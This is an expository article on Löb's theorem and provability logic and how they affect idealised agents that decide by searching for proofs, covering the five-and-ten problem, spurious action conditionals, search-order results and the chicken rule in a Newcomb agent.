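# Löb's theorem and proof-length criteria in agents that reason about themselves

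## Löb's theorem and agents that decide by searching for proofs

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, applies to formal systems that can express facts about their own proofs. Such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for sentences S that it can also prove.

Löb's theorem appeared in decision theory around 2011, when a small group of researchers, many of them writing on the forum LessWrong, were modelling an idealised decision-maker as a computer program. The program searches for mathematical proofs of what each available action would lead to, then takes the action with the best proven result. Because a program is a mathematical object, some of these proofs are about the agent itself. The agent may prove that it will not take a certain action, and Löb's theorem can make this provable merely because a proof of it would lead the agent to choose something else.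 Any claim about the action's result is then provable too, including the claim that picking up a ten-dollar note would pay nothing.

A natural repair is to trust the claim whose proof is found first, or the one with the shortest proof. But which claim that is depends on the setup of the search and the formal system. Changing either can reorder or lengthen proofs without changing which sentences are provable.

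### Peano arithmetic and its provability predicate

Most of the work uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. PA has axioms for the successor operation (adding one), addition and multiplication. It also has an induction axiom for every formula φ: if φ holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then φ holds of every number. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but a machine can check whether a given formula is one of them. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule, so a machine can check proofs too.

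The sentences of PA are about numbers, so they can't refer directly to other sentences. Kurt Gödel solved this by coding sentences as numbers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains. He assigned each symbol a number, then used elementary number theory to code a string of symbols, or a list of formulas, as a single number. The details hardly matter as long as a machine can convert an expression to its code and back. "The number p codes a correct proof of the sentence with code x" is then a checkable relation between two numbers, like "p is divisible by x", and PA has a formula for it.

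Adding "there is a p such that" to the front of that formula gives the provability predicate, which logicians write □. The arithmetic sentence □S is true exactly when S has a proof in PA. It does not specify how long the proof is or how soon a search would reach it.

Löb singled out three properties of □, now called the derivability conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* states them formally. The names below follow the LessWrong post *Löb's Lemma*.

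- Necessitation: if PA proves A, then PA proves □A. PA proves 2 + 2 = 4, so it also proves that 2 + 2 = 4 has a proof, since it can check the code of the first proof line by line.
- Distributivity: PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given a proof of "if 7 divides 91, then 91 is not prime" and a proof of "7 divides 91", one can join the two, add a line, and have a proof of "91 is not prime".
- Internal necessitation: PA proves □A → □□A. Whether or not Goldbach's conjecture has a proof, PA proves that if it has one, then it is provable that it has one.

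Necessitation and internal necessitation look alike, but Löb's argument needs both. Necessitation is a fact about PA, and internal necessitation is that same fact stated and proved within PA.

The post also warns that □ always means "provable in PA", with no extra assumptions. Someone who assumes X and derives A from it has a proof of A in PA plus X, which does not justify writing □A. The warning matters for reasoning about agents, where X is usually "the agent takes action a" and the mistake is easy to make.

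### Löb's theorem and its proof

Everything PA proves about the natural numbers is true. One would therefore expect PA to prove □S → S, "if S is provable, then S", for any S whatever. Löb, who was answering a question of Leon Henkin's about sentences that assert their own provability, found that it does not:

If PA proves □S → S, then PA proves S.

So PA proves "if Goldbach's conjecture is provable, then it is true" only on condition that PA proves Goldbach's conjecture.

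The proof uses a self-referential sentence, roughly "if I am provable, then S". Gödel's diagonal lemma guarantees that such a sentence exists. For any formula C(x) about a number x, the lemma supplies a sentence B such that PA proves B ↔ C(the code of B). Taking C(x) to be "if the sentence with code x is provable, then S" gives a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to □L → S. L and □L → S therefore have the same truth value. They may differ in meaning, but the proof needs only the equivalence.

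1. PA proves □S → S. This is the assumption of the theorem.
2. PA proves L ↔ (□L → S), by the diagonal lemma.
3. PA proves □(L → (□L → S)), by necessitation applied to the left-to-right half of line 2.
4. PA proves □L → □(□L → S), by distributivity.
5. PA proves □L → (□□L → □S), by distributivity again.
6. PA proves □L → □□L, by internal necessitation.
7. PA proves □L → □S, from lines 5 and 6.
8. PA proves □L → S, from lines 7 and 1.
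9. PA proves L, because line 8 is the right-hand side of line 2.
10. PA proves □L, by necessitation.
11. PA proves S, from lines 8 and 10.

This can feel like a trick, and the online encyclopedia Arbital presents it as one. Its page *Proof of Löb's theorem* gives an informal version with "I am Santa Claus" in place of S. Suppose L is provable. Then L is true, so if L is provable, I am Santa Claus. We supposed that L is provable, so I am Santa Claus. That establishes what L asserts, so L holds, and therefore I am Santa Claus. The faulty step is "provable, therefore true", which is available in PA only for sentences S that satisfy line 1. Without line 1, the derivation gets only as far as □L → □S.

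Gödel's second incompleteness theorem drops out as a special case. Let S be a contradiction such as 0 = 1, written ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is just another way of writing "⊥ is not provable", which is the assertion that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves this then PA proves ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. (Nothing here stops somebody from proving PA's consistency in some other system.)

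PA can also carry out Löb's argument about itself. For every S it proves the formalised version:

□(□S → S) → □S

The provability logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb, takes the formalized version of Löb's theorem as its characteristic axiom and adds ordinary propositional logic, distributivity and the rule of necessitation. Internal necessitation then follows as a theorem. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that a formula is a theorem of GL exactly when PA proves every arithmetical sentence of that form, so GL captures everything PA can prove about its own provability in GL's simple language. Unlike PA, GL is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can settle whether any given formula is a theorem.

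The provability logic GL is useful for studying agents whose choices depend only on which sentences are provable, since questions about what they do can be translated into questions in GL. It also helps that, as Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, any sentence that refers to itself only inside a □ has an equivalent in GL with no self-reference. For example, the sentence equivalent to its own unprovability reduces to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent.

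### Truth, provability, consistency and soundness

A sentence of arithmetic is true if it holds of the ordinary natural numbers, and provable in a system if the system proves it. A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true.

Soundness implies consistency, since contradictions are not true, but a consistent system can be unsound. For example, if PA is consistent, then adding the axiom □⊥, the statement that PA proves a contradiction, produces a system that is consistent but unsound. The new axiom is false, but deriving a contradiction from it would amount to a proof in PA that PA is consistent, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

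PA is sound, so every sentence of the form □S → S ("if PA proves S, then S") is true. But by Löb's theorem, PA can prove such a sentence only if it can also prove S itself.

PA doesn't prove every true sentence of arithmetic, but it does prove every true sentence of the form "program P halts with output n". Suppose P halts with output 7. Its run is a finite sequence of machine states, which a single number r can code. Checking that r codes a complete run of P, with each state following from the one before and the last showing 7, takes a long but finite calculation. PA can prove the result of any such calculation, and from this it can prove that there is a run of P ending in 7. Logicians call this property Σ₁-completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that even Robinson arithmetic, which is roughly PA without induction, is strong enough to have it. Necessitation is an instance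 of Σ₁-completeness, since □A amounts to the claim that a program searching for a proof of A eventually halts.

The guarantee does not cover programs that run forever, because they have no finished run to check. For example, PA cannot prove its own consistency, which amounts to the claim that a program searching for a PA proof of ⊥ never halts. If a program does halt, PA can also rule out the other answers, because it proves that a program has at most one output. So if P halts with 7, PA proves that P does not return 8.

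### Why decision theorists began searching for proofs

Agents that decide by searching for proofs came out of updateless decision theory (UDT), a family of decision theories that Wei Dai began in 2009. UDT grew from cases where the world contains copies or predictions of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts $1,000 in one box, and puts $1,000,000 in a second box only if it has predicted that the player will take the second box alone. Causal decision theory, the standard account in philosophy, judges an act by its effects. Since the contents of the boxes are already settled, it recommends taking both, and the player who does so leaves with $1,000. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the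 other gets 0. If the other program cooperates with some fixed probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so causal decision theory recommends defecting for any p. But p cannot stay fixed while the agent's own action varies, because identical deterministic programs must act alike. UDT treats the choice as settling what the algorithm outputs everywhere it runs, so it compares 2 for both with 1 for both and cooperates.

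Some decision theorists reject this and hold that defecting against one's own copy is rational. Those who accept it face the technical problem of working out what follows from an algorithm having a certain output. In Dai's original version, the agent computes expected utility conditional on the statement that its algorithm follows a given policy. Another approach draws a graph with a node for the algorithm and traces the effects of changing that node. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this requires finding every copy of the algorithm in the world, including copies in a different programming language or in deliberately scrambled code. It is also unclear how to represent in the graph a program that only resembles the agent, or a predictor that uses an imperfect model of it.

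An agent that decides by searching for proofs doesn't have to find the copies of itself in the world separately. It describes the world as a program that contains the agent somewhere, and looks for a proof of the form "if the agent's program outputs x, the world's program returns y". Any such proof already accounts for where the agent is, however it is embedded.

### The proof-searching agent

The usual model has two programs, a universe U that computes a payoff and an agent A that computes an action. Each has access to the other's source code, and A also has access to its own. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result of computability theory, lets a programmer write a program with access to its own source without circularity.

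*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev 2011), which credits the basic idea to Vladimir Nesov and Slepnev, writes Newcomb's problem as a program U that runs the agent A twice. U puts 1,000 in the first box, then runs A to predict its choice. If A() = 1, which stands for taking only the second box, U puts 1,000,000 in that box. Otherwise it leaves the box empty. U then runs A again to get the agent's actual choice and pays out accordingly.

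A has to find out what each action is worth. For each action a, it searches for a payoff u such that PA proves

if A() = a then U() = u.

This is an action conditional (older posts call it a moral argument). When A has a conditional for every action, it takes the action with the highest u. In Newcomb's problem, PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 1,000,000" and "if A() = 2 then U() = 1,000". Both follow from the source code of U, without analyzing the inside of A, by replacing each call to A with 1 or 2 and doing the arithmetic. An agent that finds only these two conditionals takes one box.

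*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that searches differently. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, checks each action for a PA proof that the action leads to it. It returns the first action for which it finds such a proof, or a default action if it finds none. Against its copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent starts with the payoff 3. If PA is sound, there is no proof that either action brings 3. PA proves that cooperating brings 2 and defecting brings 1, so if it also proved that one of these actions brings 3, it would prove that the agent does not take that action. But the agent would take the action because of that proof, so PA would have proved a falsehood. The agent therefore moves on to 2, finds a proof that cooperating brings it, and cooperates.

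An agent could evaluate an action a without proving anything about itself by putting a simple program that always outputs a in its own place and running U. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, grants that this would give correct values whenever the payoff depends only on what the agent outputs. But it requires U to have a marked slot for the agent, with every copy and prediction of the agent connected to that slot. Slepnev makes the same point in the comments on his post, where he notes that A is not given the code of U already divided into A and everything else. Proving things about itself lets the agent find its copies by logic, but this self-reference causes the trouble in the rest of the subject.

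### Conditionals about actions the agent does not take

The arrow in an action conditional is the "if … then" of ordinary logic, which is false only when the first part is true and the second part is false. If A does not take action a, then "A() = a" is false, so "if A() = a then U() = u" is true for every u, including 10, 0 and −1,000,000. Logicians call such a conditional vacuously true.

A needs a counterfactual, an account of what would happen if it took a. PA provides a conditional that is equivalent to this counterfactual for the action A takes but uninformative about other actions. The model works only if the agent finds informative proofs, such as those that go through the code of U, rather than vacuous ones. An action conditional is spurious when it is provable only because PA proves A() ≠ a.

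A case from Soares and Fallenstein shows that proof search can identify the wrong action as best even without self-reference. U assigns a payoff of 3 to High, 2 to Med and 1 to Low, and the agent is a one-line program that always returns Low. Their proof-searching procedure tries to find the best action for this program. PA proves that the program does not return Med, so it also proves "if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3". The procedure starts with the outcome 3, and if it considers Med before High, it names Med as the best action, even though High is better.

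Such proofs are common for more complicated agents too. If A is an ordinary program that halts, then PA proves which action A returns and, for every other action, that A does not return it. PA therefore also proves every spurious conditional about every untaken action. Slepnev draws the same conclusion for any computable universe. Writing U more carefully cannot remove these proofs, so an agent of this sort can be safe only if it acts before it reaches them.

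A proof of what A does is often too long for A to find in time. The plainest such proof traces A's run step by step, so it is at least as long as the run, search included, and A would finish before finding it. The danger is a shorter proof of A() ≠ a, which Löb's theorem can provide. Suppose that finding a spurious conditional would make A reject action a. Then "if A() ≠ a is provable, then A() ≠ a" may follow from A's source code alone, and this is the assumption of Löb's theorem, with A() ≠ a as S. In that case the spurious conditional has a proof because finding the proof would make the conditional true, which is called a Löbian trap.

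Agents that reason with probabilities face a similar difficulty. If such an agent is certain that it will not take action a, then calculating its expected payoff from a means conditioning on an event of probability zero, which the usual rules leave undefined. A proof-searching agent that has proved it will not take a can instead prove "if I take a, my payoff is u" for every value of u.

### Search order, proof length and provability oracles

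If spurious and informative conditionals are both provable, the agent's choice may depend on which it finds first. Its search order is the order in which it looks through proofs or checks whether sentences are provable. The procedure that begins with the best outcome has one search order; Benson-Tilsen allows a separate order of possible payoffs for each action, and has the agent keep the first payoff it can prove. Proof length is the number of lines or symbols in a proof. The two measures can rank the same pair of proofs differently, because a single line may contain a very large number of symbols.

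The search also has to end, but checking all proofs one by one ends only if the sentence has a proof, and no algorithm can tell in general whether it does. One solution is for the agent to give up after checking proofs up to a certain length, in which case a bounded version of Löb's theorem applies. Slepnev objects that this limit is an arbitrary number that nothing in U determines.

The other option is to assume a provability oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether a given sentence has a proof, however long. Slepnev and Benson-Tilsen both obtain one from a halting oracle, which answers whether a given program ever stops. To find out whether a sentence has a proof, they ask the halting oracle about a program that searches for a proof and stops only if it finds one.

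When A uses an oracle, its output no longer comes from a finite mechanical run that PA can check, so PA is not guaranteed to prove what A returns, though it may still do so in some other way. The oracle also changes the assumption needed to rule out false proofs about A. If A is an ordinary program that returns 1 and PA proved A() ≠ 1, PA would also prove A() = 1 by tracing the run, so it is enough to assume that PA is consistent. With an oracle, PA cannot trace the run this way, and in general one has to assume that PA is sound.

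Proof length no longer matters, because the oracle gives the same answer whether a proof has ten lines or ten billion. Search order remains only as the order in which the agent queries the oracle. As Benson-Tilsen notes, the step from "there is a proof" to "A will find it" becomes automatic, which makes the Löbian argument easier to carry out inside PA.

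## The five-and-ten problem and the order of proof search

An agent A can take a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note, and only the money matters to it. U returns 5 if A() = 5 and 10 if A() = 10. As before, A can read all the code. It records one proven payoff for each action and takes the action with the higher recorded payoff.

This is the five-and-ten problem, a very simple decision. PA proves "if A() = 5 then U() = 5" and "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" from a few lines of U's code, and an agent that records those two payoffs takes the ten. But A keeps the first payoff it finds a proof for, for each action, and "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" may also be provable.

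### How the agent proves that it takes the five

Benson-Tilsen gives a derivation in which PA proves that A takes the five. The stars mark the two steps that depend on the order in which A searches for proofs.

1. PA proves A() = 5 → U() = 5, from the code of U.
2. PA proves □(A() = 5 → U() = 5), by necessitation.
3. (*) PA proves that A finds the proof in line 1, and so records 5 for the five.
4. PA proves □(A() = 5) → □(A() ≠ 10), because a program has only one output.
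5. PA proves □(A() = 5) → □(A() = 10 → U() = 0), because a conditional with a false first part is true.
6. (*) PA proves □(A() = 5) → A finds the proof that the ten pays 0, and records 0 for the ten.
7. PA proves □(A() = 5) → A() = 5, because A takes the action with the higher record, and 5 is more than 0.
8. PA proves A() = 5, by Löb's theorem.

Lines 4 to 7 show that if PA proves A() = 5, then A records 0 for the ten and takes the five. By Löb's theorem, this implication is enough for PA to prove A() = 5. If PA is sound, A does take the five.

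The conditional "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" is spurious but true, since A does not take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that this makes the error stable. More thinking won't expose a false step, because there isn't one, and the agent never sees the payoff from taking the ten because it never takes it.

### What the agent has to know about its own search

The derivation seems to work equally well with the two notes swapped. PA proves that taking the ten pays 10. If PA proves A() = 10, it also proves A() ≠ 5, and therefore that taking the five pays 0. A then compares 10 with 0 and takes the ten, so by Löb's theorem PA proves A() = 10. But PA cannot prove both A() = 5 and A() = 10 unless it is inconsistent. So at least one of the two arguments must fail at a starred step, since the other steps are ordinary logic or follow from the code.

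Both starred steps go from "there is a proof" to "A finds it". A keeps only the first payoff it finds for each action, so a later proof of a different payoff has no effect. Line 6 therefore requires PA to prove that A would find a proof of "the ten pays 0" before any proof that the ten pays another amount, including the easy, genuine proof that it pays 10. Similarly, line 3 requires PA to prove that A does not record another payoff for the five before it finds a proof that it pays 5.

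Suppose A asks a provability oracle about one payoff at a time, starting with 5 for the five and 0 for the ten. Both starred steps then hold, and A takes the five. The mirrored argument fails because it needs A to record 10 for the ten, and PA cannot prove that A does. A asks about 0 before 10, so it records 10 only if "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" has no proof. PA cannot prove of any sentence that it has no proof. An inconsistent system proves everything, so such a result would prove PA consistent, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

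Demski and Garrabrant give a simpler agent whose code shows the asymmetry. It spends some time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. It takes the five if it finds a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the ten. Let P be the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0. If P is provable and the search is long enough, the agent finds the proof and takes the five, which makes both halves of P true. PA can therefore prove that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P, so the agent takes the five.

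Eigil Rischel, commenting on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), asked why the same reasoning doesn't prove the opposite sentence, that the ten pays 10 and the five pays 0. He worked out the answer with another commenter, Gurkenglas. The agent takes the five if it finds a proof that the five is better, and takes the ten only if it finds no such proof. A proof that the ten is better rules out a proof that the five is better only if PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

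An agent doesn't need a default action. It could search for any proof about the actions' payoffs and act on the first one that settles which action is better. Demski and Garrabrant consider such an agent, with a search that tries short proofs first. In the plain five-and-ten problem it takes the ten, because the genuine proofs are very short. They then replace U with a program that provably returns the same payoffs but is harder to predict. Genuine proofs now have to analyze this complicated code, which makes them longer. Spurious proofs can use the agent's code instead, so their length hardly changes, and the shortest proof is now spurious.

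The order in which A searches for proofs is part of its code, so an agent with a different order is a different program, and PA may prove different things about what that program does. In ordinary theorem proving, the order affects only how long the search takes.

### A model with a fixed search order

Benson-Tilsen formalizes this dependence in a theorem that predicts the agent's choice. The model allows any finite number of actions, numbered from 1. For each action, A has a fixed list of the possible payoffs. A goes down the list and asks a provability oracle whether PA proves that the action brings each payoff. At the first yes, A records that payoff and moves on to the next action. A then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff, breaking ties in favor of the highest-numbered action.

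The lists may be infinite, but most of their order does not matter. If an action's actual payoff is u and the first payoff A checks for that action is f, then A always records either u or f.

To see why, assume that PA proves the genuine conditional for every action. If A has had no yes for an action before it reaches u, it gets one there. If it has already had a yes for some other payoff, then PA proves that the action brings two different payoffs, and therefore that A does not take the action. Every conditional about the action is then provable, including the first one A asked about, so A got its yes at the first question and recorded f. PA can also carry out this argument.

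Subscripts denote actions, so u₂ is the true payoff of action 2. One payoff beats another if it is larger, or if the two are equal and it belongs to the higher-numbered action.

- Action k is above action i if uₖ beats uᵢ. Otherwise it is below action i.
- Action k dominates action i if uₖ and fₖ both beat fᵢ.
- Action k is safe if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it.

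The theorem is that A takes the unique safe action.

A Löbian trap arises when one action dominates another. If PA proves that A does not take action i, then A records fᵢ for i. Both of the payoffs A could record for an action that dominates i are better than fᵢ, so a proof that A does not take i would lead A to reject i.

The proof of the theorem assumes that A takes some action k and shows that k must be safe. If A had recorded anything other than uₖ for k, PA would have proved a false conditional. PA is sound, so A must have recorded uₖ.

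Suppose first that some action i below k dominates k. If PA proves A() ≠ k, then A records fₖ for k. For i it records uᵢ or fᵢ, and both beat fₖ, so A does not take k. PA proves all of this, which gives

□(A() ≠ k) → A() ≠ k,

and by Löb's theorem PA proves A() ≠ k. But A does take k, so PA would have proved a falsehood.

Suppose instead that k fails to dominate some action i above it. A cannot have recorded uᵢ for i, because uᵢ beats uₖ, so A would then have rejected k. So A recorded fᵢ, and uₖ beats fᵢ. Since k does not dominate i, the other half of the definition must fail, so fᵢ beats fₖ. A recorded fᵢ because the oracle returned yes to the first question about i. This answer depends only on the existence of a proof, so PA can prove that A records fᵢ. PA can therefore prove that if A() ≠ k is provable, A records fₖ for k and fᵢ for i, and rejects k. By Löb's theorem, PA again proves,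 falsely, that A does not take k.

Any action A takes is therefore safe. Two actions can't both be safe, because the lower one is safe only if it dominates the higher one, and the higher one is safe only if the lower one doesn't dominate it.

### Two search orders worked through

Let action 1 yield 5 and action 2 yield 10. Action 2 is above action 1, so the outcome depends on whether action 1 dominates action 2. Action 1 loses ties, so it dominates action 2 only if 5 and f₁ are both strictly greater than f₂.

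If f = (0, 0), A checks a payoff of 0 first for both actions. Since f₁ is not greater than f₂, action 1 does not dominate action 2. Action 2 is safe, and A takes it.

In this case, Löb's theorem rules out action 1. Suppose PA proves A() ≠ 1. Then PA also proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 0", so A records 0 for action 1. A records either 10 or 0 for action 2, and takes action 2 in both cases because a tie goes to the higher-numbered action. So PA proves □(A() ≠ 1) → A() ≠ 1, and by Löb's theorem it proves A() ≠ 1. A therefore records a spurious 0 for action 1 and a genuine 10 for action 2.

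The same argument can't rule out action 2. If PA proves A() ≠ 2, then A records 0 for action 2. It would reject action 2 if it recorded 5 for action 1, but it checks 0 first for action 1 too. A can record 5 there only if "if A() = 1 then U() = 0" has no proof, and PA cannot prove that no such proof exists.

When f = (1, 0), the only change is that A first checks whether action 1 yields 1, which it does not. Both 5 and 1 are greater than 0, so action 1 dominates action 2, and A takes action 1.

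This time Löb's theorem leads A to reject action 2. Suppose PA proves A() ≠ 2. Then A records 0 for action 2 and either 5 or 1 for action 1. Both values are more than 0, so A takes action 1. PA therefore proves □(A() ≠ 2) → A() ≠ 2, and by Löb's theorem it proves A() ≠ 2. So A records 0 for action 2, takes action 1 and gets 5.

The argument never uses the fact that action 2 yields 10. If action 2 yielded a million, the agent would still take action 1, and PA would prove this by the same steps.

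The agent with f = (0, 0) gets the 10, but its reasoning is no better. Its Löb argument never uses the fact that action 1 pays 5, so it would take action 2 however much action 1 paid. It does well here only because the better action happens to be numbered higher. Demski and Garrabrant describe a human counterpart, someone who takes the $10 and has an absurd idea of what taking the $5 would involve, such as having to be blind. The idea does no harm as long as it is about the worse option.

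### Asking about the highest payoff first

The agent can protect itself by asking about a payoff too high for any action to achieve. Benson-Tilsen writes this as f = ∞ for every action, where ∞ is a formal symbol treated as greater than any number. No true payoff exceeds ∞, so no action dominates any other. The safe action is then the one with the highest true payoff.

A now avoids the five-and-ten problem because a spurious conditional makes an action look too good. Suppose PA proves that A does not take action 1. Then "if A() = 1 then U() = ∞" is provable, and A records ∞ for action 1. A will take action 1 or another action with a record of ∞. Whichever it takes, PA has proved that the action yields an infinite payoff, which is false. If PA is sound, this can't happen, so there is no action that PA proves A does not take. A therefore records only the true payoffs, 5 for action 1 and 10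 for action 2, and takes action 2.

The strategy corresponds to the chicken rule, under which, if the agent finds a proof that it will not take some action, it takes that action immediately.

LessWrong's wiki entry *5 and 10* describes a version of the problem that looks like the opposite of this result. An algorithm reasons that it will never take the $5, so taking the $5 implies any payoff, however high, and it therefore takes the $5. The entry adds that whether an algorithm is vulnerable to this depends on what it can deduce about itself. An agent that starts by looking for a proof, for every action, that the action yields ∞ cannot complete the first step of this reasoning, because if PA is sound, it never proves that such an agent will not take the $5.

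If 10 is the highest possible payoff, asking about 10 first works as well as asking about ∞ first. The table shows the payoff from each search order, first with the original payoffs and then with the two swapped.

| First payoffs asked about (action 1, action 2) | Actions pay 5 and 10 | Actions pay 10 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | takes action 2, gets 10 | takes action 2, gets 5 |
| 1, 0 | takes action 1, gets 5 | takes action 1, gets 10 |
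| 10, 10 | takes action 2, gets 10 | takes action 1, gets 10 |

The best-first procedure of Soares and Fallenstein protects the agent from spurious proofs, because it checks whether any action brings the best outcome before it considers worse outcomes. If PA proved that the agent does not take some action, PA would also prove, vacuously, that this action brings the best outcome. The agent would then return either that action, which is impossible if PA is sound, or another action that PA proves to bring the best outcome. So either the agent gets the best outcome, or none of the proofs it finds is spurious. The procedure has no such protection when it evaluates another program, such as the one that always returns Low, because a proof that the other program does not return Med holds whatever the procedure concludes.

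Benson-Tilsen's corollary is that no other search order guarantees the best action for an agent that knows only its actions and the possible payoffs. The proof starts with the action that has the lowest f, breaking ties as before. If some possible payoff is higher than this f, another action might bring that payoff. The other action's f is also higher than the lowest f, so it dominates the first action, and A will not take the first action however much it pays. If the first action has a still higher payoff, A gets less than it could.

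The last step assumes that a still higher payoff exists, so the corollary has a small exception when the list of payoffs is finite. With possible payoffs of 0, 5 and 10, the order f = (10, 5) also gets the best available payoff every time. Action 1 dominates action 2 only if it yields more than 5, which means it yields 10, and action 2 can't do better. The exception disappears when payoffs have no upper limit.

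### The general uniqueness result

The corollary compares agents that work through fixed lists in order. A later, more general result lets the agent query the oracle in any order and combine the answers in any way.

If PA proves the genuine conditional for each action, then for any given action the oracle either answers yes for only the true payoff or, when PA proves that A does not take the action, answers yes for every payoff. In the second case the action is a blank, because the answers carry no information about its payoff. An agent therefore amounts to a rule that picks an action for each possible pattern of payoffs and blanks.

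The result includes a procedure for working out what such an agent does. The procedure starts with every action's payoff blank and finds which action the agent would take. It then fills in the true payoff of that action and finds which action the agent would take next, repeating this until the agent picks an action whose payoff is already filled in. The agent really takes that action, and PA proves that it does not take any action whose payoff is still blank.

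For the agent with f = (1, 0), both actions start blank, so it records 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 and picks action 1. Once 5 is filled in for action 1, it compares 5 with 0 and picks action 1 again. The recipe then stops, so action 2's payoff of 10 is never filled in. With f = ∞ for both actions, the agent first picks action 2 by the tie-break. Once 10 is filled in for action 2, it picks action 1, which still has a record of ∞. Once 5 is filled in for action 1, it compares the true payoffs and picks action 2.

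The recipe works because of Löb's theorem. When the agent picks a filled-in action for the second time, PA can prove that if it is provable that A takes one of the filled-in actions, then A does take one of them. With f = (1, 0), for example, a proof that A takes action 1 would make action 2 a blank. A would then take action 1 whether action 1 was a blank or had its true payoff of 5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that A takes action 1.

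Suppose an agent gets the best payoff in every simple universe, which just looks up a payoff for each action, and payoffs have no upper limit. If the recipe stopped with some action still blank, we could raise that action's payoff above all the others, and the agent would behave as before and miss it. So the recipe must fill in every action before it stops, and the agent must at some point pick each action while it is blank. Picking a blank action means taking an action that PA proves the agent does not take, which is the chicken rule. Once every payoff is filled in, the agent must pick the highest.

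The agent must always apply the rule to the same action first, but which action comes next can depend on the payoffs already filled in.

### What the results assume

The assumption that PA proves the genuine conditional for every action makes the universe transparent. Without it, A might never get a yes to its questions about some action. If the list of payoffs is finite, A records nothing for that action and never takes it, but if the list is infinite, A keeps asking forever. The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* gives up when some action has no provable payoff.

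A second agent with its own provability oracle can by itself make the universe opaque. This agent's action depends on the oracle's answers, and PA cannot rule out that the oracle answers yes to everything, as it would if PA were inconsistent. PA may then be unable to prove what the second agent does, or what U outputs. Soares and Fallenstein see the same difficulty when other agents search for proofs about the first agent's action, and when outcomes depend on chance. This is a serious limit, because much of the interest in UDT comes from interactions between agents that reason about each other.

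Benson-Tilsen also assumes that the payoff in U depends only on the action taken. Without this assumption, U could read A's code and lower the payoff of any agent that checks the highest payoff first. Such an agent might still take the best action available to it, but an agent with a different search order could get a higher payoff for the same action.

The uniqueness result assumes that the agent halts on every pattern of payoffs and blanks, including patterns that never occur. PA cannot rule those patterns out, so its proofs about A have to cover them. This assumption may be too strong. The result leaves open whether an agent without the chicken rule could still get the best payoff in every simple universe if it ran forever on some patterns that never occur.

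All of these agents also follow their code without fail, but Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a little uncertainty would solve the problem. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still run the usual argument for the case where it does.

In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's earlier post, Gurkenglas proposed a stronger approach, in which the agent always leaves an infinitesimal probability ε of taking the other note. The agent searches for a proof of how its expected payoff depends on the probabilities it chooses. Suppose it proved that the five pays 5 and the ten pays 0. It would take the five with probability 1 − ε and expect 5 − 5ε. But the ten really pays 10, so its expected payoff would be 5 + 5ε. Acting on the false claim no longer makes it true, so Löb's theorem can't be used to prove it.

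Garrabrant replied with a version in which the agent has a twin with the same code, and both get nothing if they take different notes. He argued that the agent can prove that the two act alike, which makes the ten better. It can also prove by Löb's theorem that the twin takes the five, which makes the five better. The proposal doesn't specify what to do with two conflicting proofs. Garrabrant supposed that the agent and its twin then both fall back on the five, which completes the Löbian argument. Gurkenglas answered that the agent can't prove that the two act alike, because each has its own small chance of deviating, so they match only with probability 1 − 2ε + 2ε². That answer works only if the two deviate independently.

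## The chicken rule and the traps that remain

An agent that asks about an impossibly high payoff first is safe because any proof that it won't take an action would lead it to take that action. The chicken rule gives the same protection more directly: the agent immediately takes any action it proves it won't take. This would make the proof's conclusion false, so a sound proof system can't contain such a proof. In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Nesov says he worked out the rule in April 2011, as an instruction to "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". The name comes from the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

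The rule removes the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem, but it makes the agent's evaluations depend on what the agent would do if its proof system were inconsistent. If the system is sound, it is consistent, but it can't prove its own consistency.

### The three-step agent

Nesov and Slepnev's agent A has a provability oracle for PA and does the following.

1. For each action a, in some fixed order, A asks whether PA proves A() ≠ a. If so, A takes a immediately.
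2. For each action a, A looks for a payoff u such that PA proves "if A() = a then U() = u". If some action has no such payoff, A gives up.
3. A takes the action with the highest payoff from step 2.

Step 2 can try the payoffs in any order, because A would already have stopped at step 1 if any action had two provable payoffs.

### Why it takes one box

In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, action 1 is taking only the second box and action 2 is taking both. His proof that A takes one box has two lemmas.

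Lemma 1 is that PA proves the two genuine conditionals, that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking two yields 1,000. Slepnev thinks that for this PA only needs to know that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, so that the prediction and the actual choice agree.

Lemma 2 is that PA proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose PA proved "if A() = 1 then U() = 42". Together with Lemma 1, this would give a proof of A() ≠ 1. A would then stop at step 1 and take an action that PA proves it does not take, so PA would have proved a falsehood, which can't happen if PA is sound. The same argument works for action 2.

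Soundness also means that A finds nothing in step 1. It then records 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for two, and takes one box.

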